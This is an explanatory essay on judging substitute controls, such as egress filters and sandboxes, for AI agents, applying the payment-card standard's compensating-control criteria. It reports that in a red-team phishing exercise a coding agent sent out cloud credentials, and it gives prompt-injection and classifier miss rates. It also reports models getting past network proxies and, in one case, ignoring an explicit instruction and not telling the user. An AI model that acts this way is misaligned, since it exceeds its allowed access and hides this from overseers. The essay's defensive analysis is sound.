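# When a Substitute Control Is Adequate for an AI Agent That Cannot Be Controlled Directly

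## Why a control may have to sit outside the agent

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a shell or a browser, with little human input at each step. A company that deploys one will have rules for it, such as a ban on sending customer records outside the company. The natural place to apply that rule is the agent itself, through training, written instructions, a classifier that screens its actions, or a person who approves each action. These are all forms of agent-level enforcement.

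Sometimes agent-level enforcement is unavailable or too weak, and the company has to rely on something else, such as a filter on the traffic that leaves the agent's machine. A control that stands in for a required one is a substitute control. Payment-card security calls it a compensating control and judges it by six criteria. Any such judgment requires the company to document the constraint, which is the technical or business reason it cannot apply the required control, and the objective, which is to prevent the harm that the required control was meant to prevent. The company judges the substitute by how well it meets that objective. In the customer-records case, the objective is that no outsider obtains the records, whether the agent meant to send them, fell for a trick or misread a request.

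### Five places to enforce one rule

Suppose an agent is about to attach a customer spreadsheet to a web request. The model itself is the innermost place to stop the request. It has the task and usually the spreadsheet's contents in its context, so it is better placed than any control outside it to distinguish a routine report from a leak. But a written instruction is only as reliable as the model's tendency to follow it.

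The next step is the tool call, a structured request in which the model names a tool and supplies its arguments, here a file and an address. Software between the model and the tool can check those arguments before anything runs. This adds little overhead and works as long as every action passes through the check. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that an agent which reaches a tool by another path bypasses the check. For example, a coding agent's tool call may contain only a command to run a script, and the upload happens inside the script.

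Controls on the host, the machine the agent runs on, catch more of what the agent's code does. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits what this code can reach, and the operating system applies the limits to a script's child processes as well as to the script. *ActPlane* (2026), a system that enforces agent policies in the operating system, resolved 2.0 to 3.2 times more policy violations than the alternatives in its benchmark, including prompt filters and pattern-matching on tool calls. It slowed agent workloads by 1.9%. One of the alternatives also ran in the operating system's kernel but gave the agent no feedback, so enforcing policies there probably does not explain the whole gain.

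Egress filtering controls which traffic can leave a machine or network. It often uses an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations, and blocks traffic to all others. The filter works without the agent's cooperation.

The last and outermost layer is the receiving service. A mail server that the company runs can block attachments sent from the agent's account to outside addresses. Other people's servers won't enforce this rule, so for this rule the layer helps only if the company owns the server.

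According to Surapani and colleagues, a check close to the model has more context but less power to enforce than one close to the resource. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) argues more generally that the choice of boundary determines both which operations are visible and which effects a check can block. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) builds this trade-off into its design, treating checks at the agent as "best-effort mitigation" and resting its guarantees on a small outer layer that people can audit.

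Context is lost when a rule is enforced away from the agent, so a company would normally want the rule as near the agent as possible. That may not be possible if the model follows rules only with some probability, if the company doesn't control the agent's internals, or if someone has deliberately removed the agent's safeguards.

### A model follows rules only with some probability

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, has published unusually detailed numbers on this. The main set comes from its May 2026 engineering post, *How we contain Claude across products*, whose figures measure quite different things.

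Claude Code originally asked the user for permission before each risky step, and users approved roughly 93% of the prompts. That rate alone does not prove carelessness, since most of the prompts were presumably for harmless commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) provides better evidence. By then the approval rate was 97%. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for what looked like a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The testers were not working on their own code, and a developer with something to lose might look harder. Still, user approval is a weak basis for the customer-records rule if users who have seen many prompts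 refuse only one in twenty dangerous commands.

Auto mode hands approvals to a classifier, a second model that reads each proposed action and blocks the ones it judges dangerous. According to the May post, it catches about 83% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent tries to help but exceeds what the user authorised. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* traces that figure to 52 real actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The classifier missed 17% of them, and with so few cases the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, a test closer to the customer-records rule. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that something the user had said earlier authorised the action.

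The remaining figures concern prompt injection, in which text that reaches the agent makes it follow an attacker's instructions. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and about 5 to 6% of the time within 100 adaptive attempts. Growth is expected, because if each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about 9.5% for *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 100. The measured value is lower, probably because the successes cluster in a few vulnerable scenarios. The 100-attempt rate is the relevant one for an attacker who can easily retry.

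The word "adaptive" could mislead because, according to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, human testers had refined the benchmark's pool of attacks against earlier models. Gray Swan then picked the ones that worked on several models. The benchmark has 19 scenarios. The same card reports 6.0% for Opus 4.7 within 100 attempts when the model reasons at length before acting and 4.8% when it does not.

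These numbers have improved since. By July 2026 Anthropic had retired that benchmark as too easy. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that on the replacement, attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% within 15. In a separate test of browser use with auto mode switched on, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* set that result beside OpenAI's admission the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The two are compatible, because a true success rate of 2% could easily produce no successes in 129 scenarios, and the test covered only scenarios that somebody had already thought of.

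A model can also break a rule without an attacker's involvement. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Opus 5, it found the model trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions. In one case, the model acknowledged in its written reasoning an explicit instruction not to fetch web pages by a certain route, then justified ignoring it. It fetched the page and did not tell the user. The Opus 4.8 system card describes similar attempts to get past a network proxy, a few of which succeeded, so placing a control outside the agent does not by itself prevent the agent from bypassing it.

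### A theft with nothing to detect

All of those rates depend on the agent, or the classifier watching it, having something wrong to notice. In February 2026, Anthropic ran an exercise on itself that tested a case without that condition. A researcher on an internal red team, a group that attacks its own organisation to find weaknesses, sent an employee an email that looked like ordinary collaboration. It asked the employee to run an attached prompt, which was ready to paste into Claude Code. The prompt read like a routine list of set-up steps, but one step was to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address.

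The employee ran it. Across 25 runs of the same prompt, the agent completed the theft 24 times.

The 96% and 0.1% figures are for different attacks. Gray Swan's benchmark, as Anthropic reports it, covers only indirect injection, in which the malicious text sits in a web page, document or other material that the agent reads while working for an honest user. In the exercise, the malicious text came from the user. The 96% (24 of 25) is also the success rate of one well-made prompt, not of phishing in general.

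Anthropic's explanation is that its model-level defences "anchor on user intent", meaning that they check whether an action fits what the user wants. That check makes sense when a web page tells the agent to send credentials away, because the user never asked for it. Here the user had asked for it in writing, so comparing the action with the request found no mismatch. Auto mode's classifier, for example, reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own prose or the tools' outputs, and treats the user's messages as the record of what is authorised. A forged request in that record looks like permission. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing. That seems right, and it suggests that a more obedient or more perceptive model would not have fixed this weakness on its own.

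Anthropic concluded that only a control in the environment could have prevented the transfer, either a filesystem boundary that keeps the credentials out of the agent's reach or an egress control that blocks the transfer whoever requests it. The argument is convincing about checks that rely on the user's intent, but "only the environment" is slightly too strong, because a check that ignores the user's wishes can also sit at the tool call. Anthropic has since built such a check into auto mode. By August 2026 auto mode had a category of "hard denies", which includes sending code or secrets to an external destination, and its classifier is designed never to approve these actions, even on request. But the classifier still has to recognise them. After a round of hardening, auto mode missed 7% of the synthetic attacks that the safety firm Apollo Research had written to defeat it. A user can also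 switch auto mode off, and a phishing email can ask them to do so.

An agent that answers customers' questions has to read customer records, so a filesystem boundary cannot keep those records from it the way it can keep cloud credentials from an agent that never needs them. Enforcing the customer-records rule therefore depends mostly on the other environmental defence, which limits what data can leave the agent's environment.

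### The company does not control the agent's internals

A company may have no way to change how an agent decides. The agent may be a closed product whose vendor sets the training and the safety checks, or a tool that an employee installed without asking. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) sorts the places where an operator can check an agent's actions by the access each one requires. A wrapper around each tool requires access to the agent's own code. A hook requires a coding agent that offers one. A gateway works only if the agent reaches its tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A proxy on the network path is the option for agents whose code the operator does not control.

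A product can also have all the right settings and still lack control, because users can change them. In Anthropic's August figures, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts, and 62% of users had at some point either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. A security team may therefore be relying on those prompts to protect customer records when a large share of its developers have turned them off.

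A company's claim that it cannot control an agent directly deserves some suspicion. Administrators can set Claude Code's default mode for a whole organisation, so the company may not have tried. The claim is much stronger for a personal account on a personal laptop, but the substitute control is also weaker there, because the company's network filter inspects only traffic that crosses the company's network.

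Approving a tool at installation is also not enough if the tool is hosted remotely. Anthropic notes that such a tool can change its behaviour at any time after approval, whereas a locally installed one stays as it was when reviewed.

### Someone has removed the safeguards on purpose

To find out what their models could do if misused, developers test versions that don't refuse, because a refusal reveals little about a model's ability. For example, the Opus 4.8 card describes tests of how far Anthropic's models could run a political influence operation. Anthropic used "helpful-only" versions, which lack the training that makes a model decline harmful requests. In two simulated operations, the helpful-only Opus 4.7 met 57.1% and 46.8% of the success criteria. The fully trained versions refused essentially from the first turn.

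Here the test deliberately removes agent-level enforcement, and restoring it would defeat the test's purpose. The risk is also greater than usual, because the model is pursuing a harmful task without its inhibitions. The controls that keep the test from affecting the outside world therefore have to be in the sandbox and the network around it, as they had to be in OpenAI's 2026 tests without safeguards.

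Neither better training nor a better vendor contract will remove the constraint, though better training might do so for a model that follows rules 99% of the time.

### What an outer control cannot see

A network filter can inspect the destination and bytes of traffic, but not its purpose. Surapani and colleagues similarly note that a sandbox may stop a command that would wipe a disk, but cannot determine whether the user's task authorises sending a particular email.

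Shaw's measurements give a rough estimate of how much less a control can evaluate from outside the agent. Shaw built a system that applies one policy at all four interception points and ran 1,540 synthetic cases through it. The network proxy could evaluate 831 of the 859 cases about where a request was going, but only 8 of the 336 about whose authority lay behind it, because an ordinary web request does not carry that information. The wrapper inside the agent's process evaluated all 336. This is one system, tested by its author, and the exact counts would differ elsewhere, but the proxy would still evaluate fewer of the authority cases than the wrapper.

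Rules also change meaning when they are translated for enforcement outside the agent. *ClawLess* (2026) enforces agent policies at the level of system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system. It has to translate a simple permission such as "may read" into a family of calls, some of which need different permissions depending on their arguments. The translation is cruder on the network, where "must not send customer records out of the company" becomes "may connect only to these addresses". The new rule stops the agent from fetching harmless public documentation, yet permits any upload to an address on the list. A filter that inspects contents can recover part of the original meaning, but only where it can read them, which is why *Alignment Contracts* places its mediator at points such as a web proxy or a hook that acts before encryption.

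A rule can fail silently when it is enforced at a layer that lacks the information it needs. In Shaw's system, when a call reached the policy check without a destination attached, the check treated the destination rule as "not applicable" and let the call through. An operator who deployed a correct allowlist behind a gateway with no destination settings would have had no control over destinations, even though the policy engine was working. Finding such a gap requires validation, which means testing that a control does what its documentation says in the place where the company uses it. It also requires an assessor, who judges whether the control meets the standard and cannot be the person who designed it.

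Even when a substitute filter passes validation and is working, it leaves some risk, usually called residual risk. For the customer-records rule, this includes every permitted destination that will accept a file.

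## The payment-card standard's test for a substitute control

The payment-card industry has had written rules on substitute controls since at least 2009. They are part of the *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS), a minimum set of security requirements. An industry body, the PCI Security Standards Council (PCI SSC), maintains the standard and published the current version, 4.0.1, in 2024. It covers merchants, payment processors, banks and any other organisation that stores, processes or transmits card data or could affect its security.

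The organisations that run compliance programmes decide who has to comply, not the Council. They include the card brands and the acquirers, which are the banks that process card payments for merchants. Depending on what these organisations ask for, a company hires a Qualified Security Assessor from an outside firm, uses a trained assessor on its own staff or fills in a self-assessment questionnaire.

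Under Appendix B of the standard, a company may consider a compensating control when a legitimate, documented technical or business constraint stops it from meeting a requirement "explicitly as stated" and other controls sufficiently reduce the resulting risk. Little in this test is specific to payment cards, so it can also be applied to an AI agent.

### The six criteria

A compensating control has to meet the "intent and rigor" of the original requirement. Appendix B does not define rigor, but a natural reading is how often and how thoroughly the company must act. Requirement 11.3.2, for example, calls for a vulnerability scan from outside the company's network at least once every three months. A Council-approved vendor must run the scan and repeat it as needed to confirm that the company has fixed the vulnerabilities found. A company that ran its own scan once a year with an excellent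 tool would satisfy the intent of that requirement but not its rigor.

The control must also provide a "similar level of defense", enough to offset the risk the requirement was designed to address, so a company has to know what that risk was. Most requirements come with a Customized Approach Objective, a short statement of the intended outcome. Where there isn't one, Appendix B refers the company to the explanation of purpose printed beside the requirement. The requirement to detect failures in critical security systems promptly, for example, has no objective. Its printed purpose is to keep such failures from going unnoticed for long periods, so a substitute would have to alert someone to them about as quickly as the original control would.

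Next, the control has to be "above and beyond" the other PCI DSS requirements. A company that complies with the rest of the standard has done only what it already owed, and gets no credit for that against the requirement it missed. The fourth criterion consists of three rules for applying this:

- An existing requirement cannot count as a compensating control if it already applies to the item under review.
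- An existing requirement may count if it applies to another area but not to the item under review. If the standard requires a control on one group of servers, for instance, a company that extends it to a second group may be able to count it there.
- Existing requirements may form a compensating control in combination with new controls.

The same product can therefore count in one part of a network and not in another.

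The fifth criterion requires the control to address the additional risk of not following the requirement. This overlaps with the level of defence, and Appendix B gives no separate example, but it is still a useful reminder to look for consequences beyond the original attack. For example, if a server has to run without a security update, an attacker who takes it over may be able to use it to reach other machines. A substitute that protects only the data on that server would leave this risk in place.

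Finally, the control has to address the requirement now and in the future. It cannot make up for a past failure, such as a task that was due two quarters ago and never done. In an interview PCI SSC published in July 2022, Lauren Holloway, its director of data security standards, explained that version 4.0 had added this as a clarification. She said the intention was never to let a company use a compensating control for a task it had simply failed to do.

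### Two examples from Appendix B

In the standard's example of a failed substitute, a company cannot encrypt the passwords that administrators send when they log in to a system over a network. PCI DSS requires this encryption because otherwise anyone who can read the traffic can read the passwords. The company points instead to its other password rules, which lock an account after repeated wrong guesses and require complex passwords.

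PCI SSC rejects the substitute for two reasons, either of which would be enough. The other rules do not protect against interception, because an attacker who has read a password does not need to guess it, however complex it is. The standard also already requires those rules for passwords, so the company is offering nothing extra. A new rule that doubled the minimum password length might well go above and beyond the standard, but it would not protect against interception either.

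The successful example concerns a vulnerability that an attacker can exploit over the network and that the vendor has not yet fixed. Appendix B describes a compensating control that could include all of the following:

- internal network segmentation, which divides the company's network so that fewer machines can reach the vulnerable one;
- a filter that lets only the devices that need the vulnerable interface connect to it, identifying them by network or hardware address;
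- an intrusion detection or prevention system that monitors all traffic to that interface.

This combination makes the flaw harder to reach and gives the company a chance of noticing an attempt to exploit it, but the flaw remains. An attacker who has taken over a permitted device would still get through the filter, and a system that only detects intrusions would raise an alarm without stopping the attack. The standard evidently accepts a similar level of defence without requiring an identical one.

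The examples differ mainly in where the controls sit in relation to the attack. Password complexity and lockouts work against guessing, so they don't stop an attacker who intercepts passwords. But anyone exploiting the unpatched flaw over the network has to get past the segmentation and the address filter, and the monitoring system inspects the traffic. A practical way to check a proposed substitute is therefore to trace each step of the attack that the original requirement was meant to stop and see whether the substitute interrupts it. For the customer-records rule, that means following the records from the agent's machine to an outsider.

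The number of controls matters less than whether they address the risk. Three more password rules would still not stop someone from intercepting a login, but the single control of sending it through an encrypted tunnel probably would.

The control in the successful example would not necessarily be adequate elsewhere. According to a note beside the criteria, a given compensating control will not work everywhere, because its effectiveness depends on the environment, the surrounding controls and the configuration. The assessor therefore has to judge the control where the company uses it.

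### What counts as a constraint

All of this assumes that the company really cannot meet the requirement. Holloway's typical case is a legacy system or process that nobody can update. Another case is the vendor's missing patch, a constraint that lies outside the company and will probably end when the patch arrives.

*All About INFI*, a set of slides by Council staff members O'Connor and Bloomfield, states that business convenience "to please the customers" is not a constraint and that poor planning is not a valid reason for a compensating control.

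The slides illustrate the categories with a made-up clean-air rule that requires staff to cycle to work five days a week to limit pollution. A worker who rides a quad bike instead has not met the rule. If the company provides a shuttle bus in bad weather, it has met the rule with a compensating control. A third heading, "Items Noted for Improvement" (the INFI of the title), covers unforeseen lapses whose cause the company has since fixed, such as when a worker misses a day of cycling because of a puncture and then buys a repair kit.

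The quad bike fails because it pollutes, which defeats the objective. The shuttle bus is more debatable than it looks, because it also pollutes, though less per passenger than separate vehicles would, and because people can cycle in the rain. The assessor judges whether the weather is bad enough to be a constraint rather than an inconvenience.

Business constraints raise the same difficulty. Appendix B accepts them, but neither it nor the slides set a threshold for cost or disruption. Replacing an old payment system might require closing every shop for a week, or just an unpopular budget request. It helps to ask whether the company could meet the requirement if it decided to, and what that would take.

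O'Connor and Bloomfield call compensating controls "proactive", while the assessment firm Forvis Mazars calls them "reactive" in *PCI DSS* (2026). The two descriptions are compatible because the company is reacting to a constraint it did not choose, but must plan for it and put the substitute in place before anything lapses.

The US electricity grid has a comparable arrangement, with less room for argument about which requirements qualify. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets security standards for the grid, and its *Appendix 4D to the Rules of Procedure* (2016) sets out how to request and receive a "technical feasibility exception" to them. Only certain requirements are eligible. ReliabilityFirst's *CIP Technical Feasibility Exception (TFE)*, an undated reference guide from one of the regional bodies that enforce NERC's standards, lists twelve. Appendix B of PCI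 DSS has no such list, so a company and its assessor have to decide case by case whether a requirement really cannot be met. A fixed list makes it harder to claim that a requirement is infeasible when it is only inconvenient. But whoever writes the list has to anticipate where the technology will fall short, which is difficult with something as new as AI agents.

### The worksheet

A company that uses a compensating control must fill in the six-field worksheet in Appendix C. The right-hand column of the table below shows what a company might write for the missing patch. These example entries do not come from the standard.

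| Field | What the company has to explain | Possible entry for the missing patch |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints | The legitimate technical or business reason it cannot comply | The vendor has not released an update |
| Definition of compensating controls | What the controls are, and how they address the original objective and any increased risk | Segmentation, an address filter and intrusion monitoring around the vulnerable interface |
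| Objective | The objective of the original control, and the objective that the substitute meets | Original: attackers cannot exploit known flaws. Substitute: attackers cannot reach this flaw from most of the network, and staff learn of attempts from the rest |
| Identified risk | Any additional risk from the lack of the original control | An attacker on a permitted device could exploit the flaw |
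| Validation | How someone validated and tested the controls | Connection attempts from permitted and forbidden devices, and a harmless test of the alarm |
| Maintenance | The processes and controls that keep the substitute in place | An alert whenever the filter's rules change, and a weekly check for the vendor's update |

The objective field has two parts, the objective of the original control and the objective that the substitute meets, and these may differ. According to the worksheet, the second can be the stated Customized Approach Objective but does not have to be. This gives a company some freedom, but it also lets the company swap a demanding objective for an easier one. In the example, "attackers cannot reach this flaw from most of the network" is weaker than "attackers cannot exploit known flaws". Writing both down lets the assessor see the difference and decide whether the substitute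 still offers a similar level of defence.

The validation field requires a company to describe how it tested the control, but sets no minimum standard for the testing. A company could fill it in by writing that an engineer had read through the filter's configuration, which would not establish that the filter blocks anything. Attempting a forbidden connection is better evidence because it tests the control as it runs.

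The form also has no field for an end date. This may not matter much for a legacy system, where the constraint could last for years, but it matters a good deal for a missing patch, because once the update is out the company can meet the requirement as stated and no longer has a reason to use a substitute. A careful company would use the maintenance field to record who checks whether the constraint still holds and how often.

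### From one assessment to the next

The assessor has to evaluate each compensating control thoroughly against all six criteria at every annual assessment. Between assessments, the company needs processes and controls that keep the compensating control effective.

PCI DSS describes the necessary upkeep in more detail in a set of supplementary requirements for companies that a card brand or acquirer singles out for closer scrutiny. These companies must promptly detect and raise an alert about failures of critical security controls, such as a firewall erasing all its rules or going offline. They must then restore the control, record when the failure started and ended, find the root cause and deal with any security problem that arose in the meantime. Staff also have to confirm at least every three months that people are carrying out routine security work, such as reviewing logs and firewall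 rules.

Most companies do not fall under those supplementary requirements, but they are a sensible model for anyone who relies on a substitute. Recording when a failure started and ended is especially useful, because a company that knows only that its outbound filter works today cannot tell which period to investigate. If it knows that the filter was off from Tuesday to Thursday, it can look for data that left in those three days.

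### The customized approach

Since version 4.0, PCI DSS has offered a second way to depart from the wording of a requirement. Under the customized approach, a company can meet the requirement's Customized Approach Objective with a control of its own design, even if nothing prevents it from complying as stated. Some requirements are not eligible, including the one on detecting failed security controls.

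The company has to produce much more evidence than the Appendix C worksheet asks for. For each customized control it must:

- document the control in detail and carry out a targeted risk analysis;
- test the control, recording what it tested, when, by what method and with what result;
- monitor the control and keep evidence that it remains effective.

The assessor then designs and carries out tests for that control, because the standard includes testing procedures for its ordinary requirements but cannot include them for a control that a company has invented.

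Companies that fill in a self-assessment questionnaire cannot use the customized approach unless they bring in a qualified assessor. They can report compensating controls in the questionnaire, so a small merchant can design a substitute, judge it adequate and report it without outside testing, although the acquirer or card brand may ask questions.

Oddly, the standard requires more proof for a control a company chooses than for one it is forced into. The Council may want this because a company with a free choice can fall back on the stated requirement if its evidence is poor, an option that a company with a real constraint lacks. But an attacker benefits equally from a weak control in either case, so a company that relies on a compensating control for something important has good reason to apply the customized approach's testing rules to it.

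A company cannot combine the two options in a single control, so it cannot use a compensating control to fix a customized one that fails to meet its objective. It can use both options for the same requirement on different systems. Holloway's example was the requirement to keep anti-malware software up to date. A company might use a compensating control on one type of server that has a documented constraint, use its own customized malware defences on some other systems, and follow the requirement as written on the rest.

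### Documentation and independent assessors

Companies often confuse the two options. In June 2026, PCI SSC published guidance on both, with completed examples of the templates. The guidance adds no new requirements, as Forvis Mazars notes, but it is firmer than Appendix B on two points.

One is documentation, which has to show how the control meets its objective and addresses the risks "without relying on undocumented context". If it is incomplete, an assessor may be unable to confirm that the control is in place and working. Forvis Mazars conclude that even a well-designed, fully working control can therefore put the outcome of an assessment at risk. Documentation also matters because often only one engineer knows why a substitute works. The engineer may know, for example, that the address filter is safe only because a certain server never forwards traffic. If nobody writes that down, a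 colleague can reconfigure the server without realising that the filter depends on it.

The other is independence, which means that an assessor who helped design or implement a control may not assess it. This rule appears in version 4.0.1's appendix on the customized approach but not in the one on compensating controls. According to the June guidance, it applies equally to both. The company remains responsible for developing, implementing and maintaining the control.

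The rule matters more for substitutes than for ordinary requirements. An assessor can check an ordinary requirement against a written specification, but has to judge whether a compensating control provides a similar enough defence. Someone who designed the control has already decided that it does. They are also likely to test the attacks they had in mind when they built it and miss others. Independence does not remove every pressure, since a company usually pays the outside firm that assesses it.

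### The Council's guidance on AI

In September 2025 PCI SSC published a set of principles for AI in payment environments. They are guidance, but they open with one obligation: companies must deploy and manage AI systems in compliance with the applicable PCI requirements. The Council accepts that AI systems are often hard to break down and understand, but says this complexity "does not remove the need to meet any applicable requirement". A company therefore cannot set a requirement aside just because nobody can explain how the model makes its decisions. The principles do not discuss compensating controls. Presumably a company could still document a limitation of the model as its constraint, and would then need a substitute control that passes Appendix B.

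The Council also advises companies to consider an AI system as a potential "malicious insider" when they analyse threats and rehearse their response to incidents. This assumption is demanding because an insider has valid credentials and an ordinary reason to open the files, so checks on identity or apparent purpose may miss the threat, as in Anthropic's phishing exercise. A company planning for an insider has to consider what the agent could do with its existing access, whatever its intentions.

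Several of the other principles limit the damage such an insider could do. The company should give an AI system only the access it needs, under its own revocable credentials, and keep important secrets such as cryptographic keys away from it. Staff should be able to switch it off easily. They should also log its actions, where possible with the prompts and reasoning behind them, and one human should be responsible for what it does. PCI DSS does not require segmented networks, but the Council notes that isolating AI systems at the level of the physical machine, virtual machine, operating system or container can reduce the risk.

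An AI system can give different outputs for the same input and can drift over time, so the Council wants companies to validate it before and throughout deployment. An annual assessment is a poor fit for such a system. A substitute control outside the model may be stable, but what it has to withstand can change whenever the vendor updates the model or the company gives the agent a new tool.

PCI SSC followed the principles on September 15, 2026 with a supplement, *Security Considerations for AI Systems*. It covers the use of AI in payment environments and the protection of traditional systems against attacks that use AI (Malone, *Just Published*, 2026). Like the principles, the supplement is advisory. Where it differs from a PCI standard, the standard takes precedence (PCI SSC press release, *PCI SSC Publishes Additional Guidance on Securing AI in Payment Environments*, IT Business Net, 2026).

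The supplement's advice on access comes close to recommending the kind of outer control that a company would use as a substitute. *PCI SSC calls for human approval of AI agent actions* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the Council recommends enforcing limits on an AI system's access through independent controls, such as identity-management policies and network isolation. The Council also advises against combining three things in one system: access to sensitive data, external communications and unrestricted input from untrusted sources. If a workflow needs all three, the company should divide it among agents with different permissions. This is presumably because stealing data through prompt injection requires untrusted input to carry the attack, sensitive data to take and external communications to send it out, so an agent that lacks one of them is much harder to exploit.

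The supplement recommends that companies test the safeguards before extensively testing whether the system does its job, and that they include attempts to bypass the restrictions. This order is sensible because it is harder to admit that a safeguard has failed once the system works and people want to use it.

The supplement describes two ways of supervising an agent. Either a person approves each task, or the agent carries out authorised actions under monitoring, within limits the company set in advance. Those limits include triggers for shutting the agent down and procedures for reversing its changes. Pogorelec reports that for agents with access to unencrypted card data, the Council calls for explicit human approval of any action involving that data.

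Human approval is worth having for such actions, but it would probably not pass the test in Appendix B by itself, because the testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts rarely refused a dangerous command. The supplement also warns that people who trust AI output too much can overlook its mistakes. Network isolation is the stronger candidate for a substitute because it does not depend on anyone's attention when the agent acts.

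Whether that isolation goes "above and beyond" depends on where the agent runs. The AI guidance is only advisory, so its advice on isolation does not make isolation an existing requirement. But Requirement 1.3.2 of PCI DSS already requires companies to limit outbound traffic from the environment that handles card data to what is necessary, and to block the rest. If the agent works inside that environment, an ordinary outbound filter does not count. The company would need a stricter filter, or would need to combine the ordinary one with new controls, as in the missing-patch example. For an agent elsewhere on the network, an ordinary filter could count.

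## How substitute controls have fared in audits and breaches

About a quarter of the organisations that Verizon assesses against PCI DSS rely on at least one compensating control. Verizon, the US telecoms company, employs security assessors and has published their combined results since 2010. Verizon's *The state of compliance* (2022) reports a share of 24.7% for 2019 and 30.1% for 2020. The newest figure, from its *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024), is 25.4% for 2023.

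| Year | Organisations using at least one compensating control | Organisations fully compliant at an interim check |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 37.5% | 48.4% |
| 2016 | 30.2% | 55.4% |
| 2017 | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| 2018 | 20.6% | 36.7% |
| 2019 | 24.7% | 27.9% |
| 2020 | 30.1% | 43.4% |
| 2021 | 22.2% | 38.9% |
| 2022 | 17.6% | 32.4% |
| 2023 | 25.4% | 14.3% |

The figures come from interim assessments, which take place before an organisation's formal annual assessment. Each organisation counts once, so a company with one substitute control on one old server has the same weight as a company with twenty.

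The changes from year to year deserve little weight. Verizon calls its 2021 results unreliable because it had so little data. The 2023 percentages for the individual requirements are all multiples of 1/63, which suggests a sample of 63 organisations, and the 2022 percentages fit a sample of 34. If so, the rise from 17.6% to 25.4% is from six of 34 organisations to 16 of 63. Even if the 63 were a random sample of all companies, the true share for 2023 could be anywhere between about 16% and 37%.

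The mix of companies also changes. Asia-Pacific organisations supplied 9.3% of the data in 2019 and 23% in 2020, and Verizon thinks this shift explains much of that year's jump in full compliance. This shift may also have affected the figure for compensating controls.

### What companies replace, and why

Verizon's *2015 PCI Compliance Report* contains what the company believed to be the industry's first analysis of compensating controls, covering assessments from 2012 to 2014. Companies most often used a substitute for some part of Requirement 8, on identifying users and checking their passwords (67% of companies). Next came Requirement 3, on protecting stored card data (48%), Requirement 2, on secure configuration (41%), and Requirement 1, on firewalls (33%). No company used one for encrypting card data in transit or for restricting access to people who need it. The most common single case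 was a test of the rule that card numbers must be unreadable wherever a company stores them, which 42% of companies could not pass and used a substitute for.

The pattern has since shifted towards software maintenance. In 2020 organisations most often used compensating controls under Requirement 6, on secure systems and software, and 13.9% used one for the control that requires protecting software from known vulnerabilities, mainly by installing patches. Requirement 6 led again in 2023 at 15.9%, followed by Requirement 8 at 9.5% and Requirement 11, on security testing, at 7.9%. No other requirement exceeded 3.2%. The PCI standard's own example, a missing patch, is therefore close to the typical case.

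The fall under Requirement 8, from 67% to 9.5%, is not good evidence that behaviour changed that much, because the two sets of figures are probably not comparable. The earlier figures pool three years of assessments and end in 2014. In Verizon's later series, only 37.5% of organisations used any compensating control in 2015. The ranking of the requirements is more informative than the percentages.

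In Verizon's 2015 report, a third of the technical constraints that companies cited were limitations of an operating system or application. Another 12% came from vendors that restrict what a customer may change, for example by ending support if the customer installs extra software. Among the business constraints, 36% were internal operational limits and another 36% were shortages of money or staff.

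The PCI standard is vague about cases like that last group. Verizon holds that the cost of a control is not a legitimate constraint by itself, "though inability to fund the implementation might be". It concedes that one assessor might reject a substitute that another accepts. In 2015 assessors also had no public collection of past decisions to consult, so each accepted compensating control in these data reflects a particular assessor's judgment that it was good enough.

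Companies do not seem to gain much from using substitute controls. Verizon's assessors found that substitutes rarely took less time and effort than meeting the original requirement. They also regarded most substitutes as temporary, since many constraints, such as a late upgrade, should disappear within a year or so.

### How long compliance lasts

An assessor's approval shows only that a company was compliant at the time of the assessment. In 2014 Verizon looked at companies that had passed a full assessment and then had an interim one less than a year later. Only 28.6% were still fully compliant, and only 48% still met all of Requirement 1, which covers the firewalls that filter traffic into and out of a network. More than half had therefore let some part of their firewall controls lapse within a year of passing, which is the most relevant finding for anyone who plans to rely on an outbound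 filter.

The share was higher in most later years, peaking at 55.4% in 2016. But nearly all the organisations in the table had passed an earlier assessment, and only 14.3% were fully compliant when Verizon checked in 2023. Verizon attributes part of that drop to the work of moving to version 4.0 of the standard.

Full compliance is a strict measure, since one missed scan is enough to lose it. In 2023, the average organisation had more than 95% of the required controls in place. But an attacker may need only one lapsed control, and a high average does not help a company whose lapsed control was a substitute for another.

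Verizon attributes the lapses to a "fire and forget" approach at many organisations, which installed a control, passed the assessment and did not measure afterwards whether the control still worked. Version 3.2.1 of the standard, in force until March 2024, did not explicitly require organisations to test how robust or effective their controls were overall.

### What the audit data cannot show

None of this shows how often substitute controls fail compared with the originals. To calculate that, someone would have to record whether each control was an original or a substitute and whether it was still working at a later date. Verizon publishes separate figures for the use of substitutes and for lapsed controls, so its data don't show how many of the lapsed controls were substitutes.

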